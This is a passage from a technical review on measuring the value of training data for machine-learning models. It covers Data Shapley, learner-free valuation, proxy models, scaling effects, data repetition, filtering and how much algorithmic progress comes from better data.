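Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by valuing each example at the moment the model learns from it. Training moves the weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. For a step that small, the examples' effects on the test loss nearly add up. The order of arrival then makes no difference, and an example's Shapley value for the step is simply its own effect:

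value of *z* at one step = η × *g*(*q*) · *g*(*z*).

Both gradients are computed at the weights for that step, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. The value is positive when learning from *z* also lowers the loss on the test example *q*. The total value of *z* is the sum of its values from every step in which it appeared. On GPT-2, the approximation of a single step was generally off by less than 10%.

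Wang and colleagues applied this to the Pile, a public collection of text that its makers had already filtered, and found that about 16% of the text had a negative value. Training on the rest was faster and produced a better model. They also found that general text contributed most early in training, while text close to the test task contributed most later. A passage still contributed to the model's performance on test text about the same topic even when completely reworded.

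The method needs the test data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, so it can't value data for a task that comes up later. It also calculates each step's value from weights that the full dataset produced, so the total fairly describes how this model learned but doesn't predict how a model would turn out without a given data source.

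Training data is harder to value in reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become its training data. Removing one attempt changes the model slightly, and the changed model then makes different attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that measurements must include this effect on future data, which methods built for a fixed dataset leave out.

### Dropping the learner

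A buyer may need to value data before choosing a learner. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, value it by how closely it resembles a trusted validation set, a sample of the task that the buyer cares about. They measure the gap with optimal transport, the least total effort needed to rearrange one collection into the other. Moving a labelled image costs more the more the image has to change and the more the images in the two classes differ. An example has a high value if giving it more weight would bring the two collections closer together. Their justification is an upper limit on error:

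validation loss ≤ training loss + *k*ε*W* + a remainder.

*W* is the distance between the collections, *k* limits how sharply the loss can change, and ε limits how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes a little. The remainder is small if the two collections label similar images the same way.

LAVA values data without choosing a specific learner, but it relies on assumptions, mainly that the model is smooth and that the validation set represents the task. The value still depends on the task and the other data. It can also depend on a learner, since Just and colleagues first trained a neural network on 10,000 validation images to turn each image into the features they compared, and a different network could give different distances. The limit holds for any smooth enough model, but two models under the same limit can perform very differently.

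In its developers' own tests, LAVA found deliberately corrupted images far faster than the alternatives. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven valuation methods on small training sets of 1,000 examples, and no method was best throughout. LAVA was the best at finding examples with noise added to their features, but about as good as random guessing at finding wrong labels. A later version, *SAVA* (2024), processes the data in batches and handles millions of examples.

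Learner-free values stay the same when the algorithm changes. This makes them look attractive for judging whether data lasts, but it also means they cannot show when a new algorithm removes the need for a dataset. For example, the learner-free value of human Go games would have stayed the same even as AlphaZero made those games unnecessary.

### Noise between runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and a related method called TracIn gave inconsistent values when that order was reshuffled. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that a valuation should predict how data changes the whole spread of results across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the random choices, but then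 the value applies only to one particular model. Valuing data for future models requires averaging over many runs, because if scores vary by two points from run to run, a single comparison cannot detect that a dataset is worth one point.

### Using values to choose data

Picking the data with the highest values, the obvious use of data values, can produce the worst combination. Suppose the developer can afford only two of the three sources. A and B have the highest Shapley values, but they are the worst pair with either learner, scoring 44 against 60 with the old one and 61 against 85 with the new one.

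Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that the problem is general. Without some knowledge of how scores depend on data, no rule that uses only Shapley values can be sure to beat random guessing at telling which of two datasets is better. In their example, three data owners each have a value of one third if each covers a different third of the test, but also if two of them hold the same data covering two thirds and the other covers the rest. All pairs of owners do equally well in the first case, but in the second the pair with identical data does worse than the others. Wang and colleagues also showed that selection works when a collection mixes clean and bad examples and swapping a bad one for a clean one never hurts, because the clean ones then get the highest Shapley values. This fits with Ghorbani and Zou's finding that mislabelled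 examples had some of the lowest values.

Results on larger models are mostly disappointing. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used several methods to choose fine-tuning data for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested the tuned model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and mixed reasoning (BBH).

| How the data was chosen | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computing cost |
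|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of three draws) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations, weighted | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS, a more elaborate gradient method | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Both gradient methods, which are closely related to influence functions, did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests. The three random draws ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU, so many of the differences in the table are about the size of the noise. In pretraining, a simple classifier that rates how educational a web page is matched or beat nearly every other method. However, Jiao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps on the chosen pretraining data, and better selection might help more over a full run. Valuation methods did better at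 tracing a fact to the passages that support it, once the researchers had changed names in the text so that keyword matching no longer revealed the answer.

Some attempts at selecting training data have succeeded. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes selecting data for models of up to two billion weights by differentiating through training, as MAGIC does.

In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences from which a model learned a particular property, such as the use of "himself" or "herself" or the link between Warsaw and Poland. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text with every sentence that had the property removed, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. They then looked at which sentences the influence functions ranked highest. On average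 the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many lacked the property. The largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a leading model learns from.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores for a model of 67 million weights by retraining 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, which would not have been feasible at a larger scale. The paper also cautions that influence functions may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group has a measurable effect. This is the same problem as with A and B, and it is likely to be common on the open web, where pages are constantly copied.

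Whole datasets are easier to test directly than single sentences because there are fewer of them. A developer with ten sources needs eleven training runs to compute leave-one-out values and 1,023 to compute exact Shapley values. Even eleven runs are too many at the scale of a leading model, so developers have to use small proxy models.

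## Does a dataset's measured value carry over to a new model?

Developers who cannot afford to retrain a leading model with and without each dataset use a proxy model, which is small and cheap to train. They measure how the data affects the proxy and assume it will affect the large model in much the same way. Any claim that a dataset will outlast today's models needs a similar assumption, because developers can only measure its value now on models they will soon replace.

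Experiments so far suggest that a dataset's measured value carries over best to a larger model with the same architecture, less well to a model with a different architecture, and worst to a different task.

### Larger models of the same design

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested proxies for language models. The reference model had 760 million weights, the most the researchers' university budget allowed, and the proxies started at 40 million. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. A proxy with 13 times fewer weights therefore trained on about 13 times less text, and because compute grows with both, it used about 175 times less compute.

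Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of each size on ten datasets. Six were ordinary collections: a broad web mixture, arXiv papers, other academic articles, books, Wikipedia, and documentation files from software projects. The other four were web text picked by selection algorithms, including one set of the passages that an algorithm predicted would do the most harm. The researchers then measured every model's loss on six tests, two of general text and four of specific language skills.

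When compared test by test, the ten losses of a 57-million-weight proxy, which used 175 times less compute, generally correlated strongly with the reference model's, so text that was good for the small model was usually good for the large one. The smallest proxy used 370 times less compute. It still tracked the reference model on four tests but tracked it less closely on SQuAD, which asks questions about a Wikipedia passage, and TriviaQA.

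The proxies' poor performance on the tests doesn't seem to explain these failures alone. On two multiple-choice tests, some proxies did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still correlated strongly with the reference model's. Loss can fall as the right answer becomes slightly more probable, long before the model starts choosing it. This is useful for developers, but it also means that a proxy's own score is a poor guide to whether it measures the data's value reliably.

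Suppose the relationship between the two models were an exact straight line, *L* = *a* + *b*ℓ, where ℓ is the proxy's loss and *L* is the large model's. Then for any two training sets *T*₁ and *T*₂,

*L*(*T*₁) − *L*(*T*₂) = *b* × [ℓ(*T*₁) − ℓ(*T*₂)].

The ranking of the datasets would carry over perfectly, and so would the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The gaps themselves would be multiplied by *b*, and finding *b* would take at least two training runs of the large model. So even with an ideal proxy, a developer can know which dataset is better without knowing how much better.

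The experiment is limited evidence about a dataset's value. The ten bodies of text included Wikipedia, software documentation and deliberately harmful text, and a high correlation is easier to get across such different texts than across ten similar web collections. Each model also trained on just one of the ten, so the experiment did not measure what a dataset adds to a mixture. The reference model was also small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights in 2020, about 230 times as many. With the same amount of text per weight, training a model that size would need about 53,000 times as much compute as the reference model, far beyond the range that Khaddaj and colleagues tested.

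### Using a proxy to choose data

Valuing single examples is harder than ranking whole collections. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, one of the less compute-intensive influence methods, to value the training images of classifiers that shared a design but differed in width. They then measured how well each classifier's values predicted the largest one's behaviour, using the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, the largest classifier's own values scored 0.21, and values from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the score fell sharply only when the classifier supplying the values was more than 1,000 times smaller.

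A drop from 0.21 to 0.19 offers limited reassurance, because 0.21 is already low and there was little accuracy to lose. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might behave differently. MAGIC, which scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, would be a much stronger test, because its values may capture details that depend on the model's size.

They also used proxies to choose training text for the 760-million-weight model from a pool of 160 billion tokens, aiming for good results on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. Even the smallest proxy, with 125 million weights, chose text that worked much better than a random sample, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's compute. Selecting text is probably more sensitive to proxy size than comparing whole collections because it relies on estimates for individual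 passages, whose errors tend to cancel out across a collection.

The proxy also saves less compute overall than in training alone. Training the 125-million-weight proxy took about 34 times less compute than training the reference model, but the whole procedure took only about six times less, because most of the compute went to valuing the 80 million passages in the pool.

In *ICONS*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested data selection on larger models that answer questions about images. They used a 7-billion-weight model to pick 20% of a fine-tuning set of 665,000 examples, then trained a 13-billion-weight model from the same family on that subset.

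| How they chose the 20% for the larger model | Performance relative to the full set |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.7% |
| With the 7-billion-weight model | 97.3% |
| With the 13-billion-weight model itself | 98.1% |

(Wu and colleagues' text gives 98.1% for the subset chosen with the smaller model, but the individual test scores average 97.3%.)

These percentages are high mainly because a random fifth of the data already does well. Choosing data with the larger model gained 2.4 points over random selection and choosing with the smaller one gained 1.6, so about two thirds of the benefit carried over. That fraction is uncertain, because when Wu and colleagues repeated their method on the smaller model, results varied by about 1.2 points, more than the 0.8-point difference between the two ways of choosing. They describe this as a test across architectures, but the models differed mostly in size.

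### When a larger model needs more data

Larger models usually train on more text, which can change which data is best. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied models that learn to match images with captions and found that the best subset of the data depends on the compute budget. High-quality data is scarce and quickly loses its usefulness when a model trains on it repeatedly, so with enough compute it is better to include lower-quality data that the model has not yet seen.

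Suppose a developer has one billion tokens of excellent textbooks and 200 billion tokens of ordinary web pages. At 20 tokens per weight, a proxy with 50 million weights needs one billion tokens, so one pass through the textbooks is enough. A model with five billion weights needs 100 billion tokens, which would take 100 passes. The proxy might do best on textbooks alone, while the large model would almost certainly do better with web pages added. Results from a proxy are therefore most reliable for sources large enough to train the bigger model without much repetition.

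Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, found that the ranking of single examples also changes as a dataset grows. An example's marginal value is its average effect on the model's loss when added to *k* other examples drawn at random, and it roughly follows

value ≈ *c* / *k*ᵅ.

*c* and α vary from one example to another. The exponent α sets how quickly an example loses value as the dataset grows. If α is 1, ten times more data makes the example worth a tenth as much, and if α is 1.5, about a thirtieth as much. Most of the exponents fell between 1 and 1.5.

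This difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two examples as the dataset grows, even if the examples and the learner stay the same. If one example has *c* = 40 and α = 1.5 and another has *c* = 2 and α = 1, the first is worth 0.04 and the second 0.02 in a dataset of 100. At 400 they are equal, and at 1,000 the first is worth only about 0.0013 and the second 0.002.

Covert and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by choosing 20 new examples to add to an existing dataset. They chose some for their predicted value in a dataset of 100 and others for their predicted value in a dataset of 1,000. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews.

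| How they chose the 20 examples | CIFAR-10, added to 100 | CIFAR-10, added to 1,000 | IMDB, added to 100 | IMDB, added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value at 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Predicted value at 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A version of the Data Shapley value | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| At random | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best examples for a small dataset were barely better than random ones in the larger dataset. This effect does not always occur. On a third dataset, of physics measurements, both sets of predictions worked about equally well in the larger dataset.

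In some of Covert and colleagues' tests, the examples that kept their value longest were those close to the boundary between two categories. This is probably because almost any clear example helps a model that has seen very little data, but once it has seen a lot, it learns mainly from borderline cases. If the same is true of language models, easy, typical material would lose its value first as developers' collections grow. This is a guess, because the tests used only simple models and small datasets.

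### A different architecture

Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, computed Shapley values for training examples with four simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, and tested them on quite different kinds of learner, including a small neural network. They removed the examples in order, starting with the most valuable, and retrained each new learner as they went. Across nine datasets, the new learner's accuracy generally fell in much the same pattern as the original classifier's had.

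This is encouraging, because logistic regression and neural networks learn in very different ways. But Schoch and colleagues tested only the removal of valuable examples, so it is unclear whether low values carry over too. The transferred values were clearly useful, but we can't tell how much accuracy they lost in the transfer, because the study had no values computed from the neural network to compare them with. Computing those for one of the datasets would have taken nearly four months.

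Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, studied a smaller change of architecture. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, 7,540 times, each time on a random half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then adapted each trained classifier to a second task, such as classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. A category's value was the average difference in performance on the second task between classifiers that had trained on it and classifiers that had not. When they used these values to choose which categories to drop for a 50-layer ResNet, they found that the values carried over "relatively well". However, the two networks are similar, and both are convolutional.

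Covert and colleagues found less encouraging results. They estimated how quickly each example loses value as the dataset grows, using logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. The correlations between learners' decay exponents ranged from −0.04 to 0.50, so an example that kept its value under one learner often lost it quickly under another. This may matter more for whether data lasts than the agreement that Schoch and colleagues found, because two learners can agree about which examples are valuable today and still disagree about which ones will be valuable once the dataset is ten times larger.

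None of these experiments replaced a convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of change that separates one algorithmic generation from the next. Google's 2020 experiments give some indication of what would happen. Transformers overtook comparable convolutional networks only after pretraining on the company's private image collection, so the extra images helped the transformers more. A developer who had measured the collection's value with a convolutional network would have underestimated its value to a transformer.

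### A different task

Jain and colleagues also moved their values to new tasks, which allows a comparison between changing the task and changing the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the task the values were computed for, dropping the ImageNet categories with the most negative values raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%. They then used the CIFAR-10 values to choose which categories to drop for other tasks. This worked better than dropping categories at random, but not as well as using values computed for each task, and they concluded that the values were "relatively task-specific".

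Some of the reasons are easy to see. ImageNet's tailed frogs are valuable for CIFAR-10 because frogs are one of CIFAR-10's ten categories, and they would presumably matter less for telling car models apart. Other effects are harder to predict. For example, an ImageNet photograph of a flying lawnmower made classifiers worse at recognising an aeroplane of a similar shape. Choosing data by topic isn't reliable either. When Jain and colleagues kept only the ImageNet categories related by name to the bird species in one task, accuracy fell from 38.4% to 26.7%. Most of ImageNet's value for identifying birds evidently came from the variety of the whole collection.

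Wu and colleagues found large differences between tasks even within one type of model. For each of ten tests of answering questions about images, they picked the 20% of training examples that seemed most useful. The picks for the English and Chinese versions of one test overlapped by 67.4%, but the picks for the English version and for GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, overlapped by only 3.3%. Two random picks of 20% would overlap by about 20%, so an example picked for one of these last two tests was less likely than chance to be picked for the other.

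They dealt with this by choosing examples that ranked highly for several tests. On eight tests not used in the selection, a model trained on this subset averaged 101.6% of the performance of a model trained on the full dataset, compared with 91.8% for a random subset. The new tests were still questions about images, so this was a modest change of task. The result does suggest that data chosen for many purposes is more likely to keep its value than data chosen to raise one score, especially if developers lose interest in that score after a year or two.

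Tasks often change when a new generation of models arrives. Early language models mostly had to predict or classify text, while developers now want models that write working software over many hours. A dataset's measured value on the older tasks may be a poor guide to its value on the newer ones, even if the architecture has hardly changed.

### A different training method

All of these studies kept the training method essentially the same when they moved values from one model to another. Khaddaj and colleagues pretrained both the proxies and the reference model, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both of theirs. Jain and colleagues came closest to changing the method, because they valued pretraining data by its effect after a second stage of training, but in that stage the model still learned from labelled examples.

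None of these studies measured how reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, changes the value of pretraining data. It could raise or lower the value of older data. For example, a collection of worked mathematics solutions might clearly improve a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning might teach the next model to solve the same problems by trial and error, and the solutions would then add nothing, much as AlphaZero did not need human Go records. Or the next model might need the solutions to solve any problems at all, and without a few successes it would have nothing to learn from. In that case the solutions would become more valuable.

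Researchers could test this with a version of Jain and colleagues' design. They would pretrain several small models with and without the solutions, put each through the same reinforcement learning, and compare the gap between the two groups before and after. The number of training runs would be manageable, but small models may be too weak to solve any of the problems during reinforcement learning. Researchers would then learn little about a larger model that can solve them.

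## Do better algorithms make old data worth more or less?

When a learning algorithm improves, the data it learns from can gain or lose value. Researchers have kept a body of text fixed and looked for better ways to train on it, and the best methods now get results that would once have taken five or ten times as much text. Data loses value most clearly when a new method produces its own examples, as AlphaZero did with Go. Less obviously, a model that gets more out of the text it already has benefits less from the next batch of similar text.

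### More passes over the same text

The amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Developers who run short of new text can train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results, repetition costs almost nothing for about four passes, further passes help noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the benefit ends at around forty. They described this with a number of effective tokens,

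*D*′ = *U* × [1 + *c*(1 − exp(−*R*/*c*))],

where *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of extra passes, and *c* is a fitted constant that sets how slowly repetition loses its value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that *D*′ has a ceiling, which is *U*(1 + *c*). If the formula held in general, a fixed body of text would have a fixed maximum value, no matter how much compute a developer spent on it.

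Kim and colleagues found that the limit depends on how the model is trained. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. Meta used 75,000 times as many tokens for Llama 3. With standard settings, the models eventually memorised the text, and their loss on new text rose. Larger models hardly helped, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

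Kim and colleagues got better results with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew. The team also used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts from different random weights and probably picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average does better than a single model.

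The standard recipe reached a loss of 3.75. Strong weight decay would lower the loss to 3.43 with infinitely large models, and combining infinitely many of those models in an ensemble would lower it to 3.17. Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. These estimates are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe.

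Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every model has to process every request. So Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million weights write new text, then trained one model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The first version of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also includes a test on mathematics. The researchers continued training Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, on 4 billion tokens from a mathematics dataset of 73 billion. Repeated passes, smaller batches and an ensemble of eight models gave higher average accuracy on three mathematics tests than ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The other 69 billion tokens may still have been useful, because the researchers used only ordinary training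 on the full dataset. With the better methods, the full dataset might have given higher accuracy than the 4 billion tokens.

Other researchers have delayed memorisation in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small model on 75 million tokens for 100 passes. With plain repetition, the model performed best after 16 passes, then got steadily worse. When they replaced some input tokens with random ones, trained on part of the text backwards and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead than the next one, the lowest loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, had the model predict the next token from both a clean copy and a partly blanked-out copy of each passage. When added to strong weight decay, this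 helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

Old general text can also make scarce specialised text more useful. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general text back into the fine-tuning data and got better results on the specialised task, even though a smaller share of the data then resembled that task. The improvement was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much instruction-following data, 1.49 times as much mathematics, but only 1.09 times as much code. The method also helped a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights answer questions in Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl.

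### A contest with 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest on the same problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, with almost unlimited compute on the main track, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. *q0* (2026) lists the losses that ordinary training reaches with 100 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Interpolating between those losses gives the amount of text that ordinary training would need to match each contest record.

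| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Text that ordinary training would need | Hours on an eight-chip machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model of 2.7 billion weights with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 390 million tokens | 0.8 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 520 million tokens | 6.7 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous model's predictions | 3.126 | 800 million tokens | 16 |
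| 19 March | Larger models that run some layers several times | 3.045 | 1.0 billion tokens | 88 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 1.2 billion tokens | 272 |

Q Labs announced in March that it had reached tenfold data efficiency. By April the gain was about twelvefold, but entrants were using about 350 times as much compute as the contest's first entry. An ordinary small model processes the text once in about 30 seconds on one of these machines, so the April record took over 30,000 times as much compute as that single pass.

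For ordinary web text, that is a bad trade, since a developer can download ten times as many pages. These methods are most relevant to data that is hard to get more of, such as text in Basque or the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. Small changes in loss also make a big difference on this scale. Ordinary training gains only 0.08 in loss between 1.0 and 1.4 billion tokens, so the step from tenfold to twelvefold was an improvement of just 0.044.

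Data-efficiency figures from different experiments are hard to compare because each depends on its baseline. Kim and colleagues measured their gain against a recipe that already repeated the text, whereas the Slowrun's baseline is ordinary training with more text. A weak baseline can make almost any method look impressive. For example, Kotha and Liang improved the data efficiency of mathematics text 28-fold just by lowering the learning rate during the last tenth of training instead of throughout.

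Gains seem to be much smaller when a contest also limits the number of passes over the data. Entrants to the smallest track of the BabyLM contest get 10 million words and may train on at most 100 million in total, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, raised its overall score from 42.02 to 42.25 between two models. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. BabyLM's score combines nine measures and cannot be converted into a Slowrun loss, but the comparison fits the idea that much of the recent gain in data efficiency comes from using more compute.

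### What the next token adds

A developer deciding whether to buy more text cares about how much the next batch would improve the model. Loss usually falls along a curve of the form

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* / (*gN*)ᵇ.

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *L*₀ is the loss that would remain however much text the model saw, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. The factor *g* is the algorithm's data efficiency, which is 1 for the old algorithm. If *g* is 10, the new algorithm does as well with 100 million tokens as the old one did with a billion. The slope of the curve gives the amount by which one more token lowers the loss:

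effect of one more token = *ab* / (*g*ᵇ*N*ᵇ⁺¹).

So the new algorithm divides the effect of each extra token by *g*ᵇ. With the illustrative values *g* = 10 and *b* = 0.3, the effect roughly halves.

Kim and colleagues' own fits give a milder result, with *b* between 0.23 and 0.24 and *L*₀ between 1.89 and 1.96 for all their recipes. Setting *b* to 0.235 and *L*₀ to 1.9 gives a curve that predicts the effect of another 200 million tokens.

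| | Standard recipe | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 200 million tokens | 3.75 | 3.17 |
| Predicted loss with 400 million tokens | 3.47 | 2.98 |
| Improvement from the second 200 million | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Suppose two publishers each own half of the 400 million tokens. Removing either half would raise the model's loss by 0.28 with the standard recipe and by 0.19 with the best recipe. Each publisher's text is therefore worth about a third less at the margin with the best recipe, even though the two halves together produce a much better model. As with the near-duplicate sources A and B, a better algorithm can raise the value of a whole collection while lowering the value of every replaceable part.

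This result depends on measuring value in units of loss. With either recipe, the second 200 million tokens remove the same share, about 15%, of the loss that more text could still remove. If customers value a small improvement at the frontier more than a large improvement in a poor model, the text could also earn more even as its effect on loss shrinks.

The formula also leaves out the size of the model. Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that a shortage of text hurt the larger models more. Some algorithmic improvements work mainly by making larger models trainable, and these could increase the value of additional text, so the effect depends on the kind of improvement. Strong weight decay both gets more out of each token and lets developers use larger models without memorisation.

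*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating examples of long step-by-step reasoning during fine-tuning works better than adding new ones. A developer fine-tuning this way would have little reason to pay for more such examples.

### Filtering the same crawl again

A dataset can also gain value when developers find a better way to select from it. Common Crawl's copies of the web contain a lot of spam, duplicated text and page menus, and each new generation of filters has been better at removing them. The test Beren proposed, training old and new recipes on old and new data, measures how much this has helped, and Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

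Patel and Han took one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, enough to train a model of about 300 million weights on 6 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per weight. Because the datasets differed, Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, instead of their losses.

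Switching from the 2019 data (OpenWebText) to the 2025 data (UltraFineWeb) helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Most of the datasets were selected from the same Common Crawl, so better filters made old web pages far more useful, while the early filtered collections fell behind. Developers who kept the raw crawl therefore had an asset that gained value over time, unlike those who kept only the 2019 selection.

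Newer data was not always better. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because those sources have little to do with the tests. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a test of code or chemistry.

The experiment also comes closer than the proxy studies to measuring whether a dataset's value depends on the algorithm. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. A better dataset therefore added roughly the same number of points with an old recipe as with a new one. But each combination in that comparison was trained only once, and the remaining 12% mixes noise with real interactions between recipe and dataset.

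The gains from data and algorithms look less independent when measured in compute. If they simply multiplied, the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data together would reduce the compute needed about 44-fold. Patel and Han estimate a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, only slightly more than the data's contribution alone. A likely reason is that the best combination reached the target score with so little compute that the newer recipe could hardly help, since several of its features matter mainly in large models. Measured this way, much of the benefit of a better recipe disappears once the data is good.

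Patel and Han warn that filtering might matter less for leading models, which can absorb much more text of mixed quality. The best filter also depends on the compute budget. They note that developers cannot refilter a finite crawl forever.

### How much algorithmic progress is really data?

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model pretraining about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared published models, so the figure includes any gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that most of this progress might come from better data.

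Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They removed individual improvements, such as the normalisation method and the optimiser, from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these changes and the switch to the transformer gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale.

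The largest gain depended on scale. Before the transformer, most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and amount of text.

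That leaves a gap of about 6.5-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in their extrapolation or many small innovations. Even if the whole gap came from data, it would be just under a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. But they ran no experiments that changed the dataset. Based on other papers, they estimated that data contributed threefold or less, but they called the figure highly uncertain and left it out of their total.

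Gundlach and colleagues base their figure mainly on DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that filtered one huge pool of Common Crawl text in many ways and trained comparable models on the results. DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold gain in compute efficiency for its best dataset. Gundlach and colleagues give more weight to its comparison of older web datasets, most of which were within a factor of three of one another.

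Data thus contributes about two thirds of the progress in Patel and Han's experiment, again on a logarithmic scale, but less than a fifth in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Much of this gap comes from the dates the studies cover. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study leaves out the switch to transformers, the biggest architectural change of the period. Better data seems to have mattered more than better algorithms within one algorithmic generation, but less when the architecture changed.

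The two groups also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues used loss on held-out text, which works well for comparing architectures on one dataset but poorly for comparing datasets, because loss is low on predictable text. A collection of repetitive advertisements could score better than a library of textbooks. Tests of ability avoid that problem but favour datasets that resemble the tests.

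The transformer's growing advantage also made old crawls more valuable, as it did with Google's private image collection. An LSTM gains relatively little from a very large crawl, but a transformer can make use of its size.

### When the algorithm produces its own examples

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A later version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same basic algorithm but started from human games and features that people had designed.

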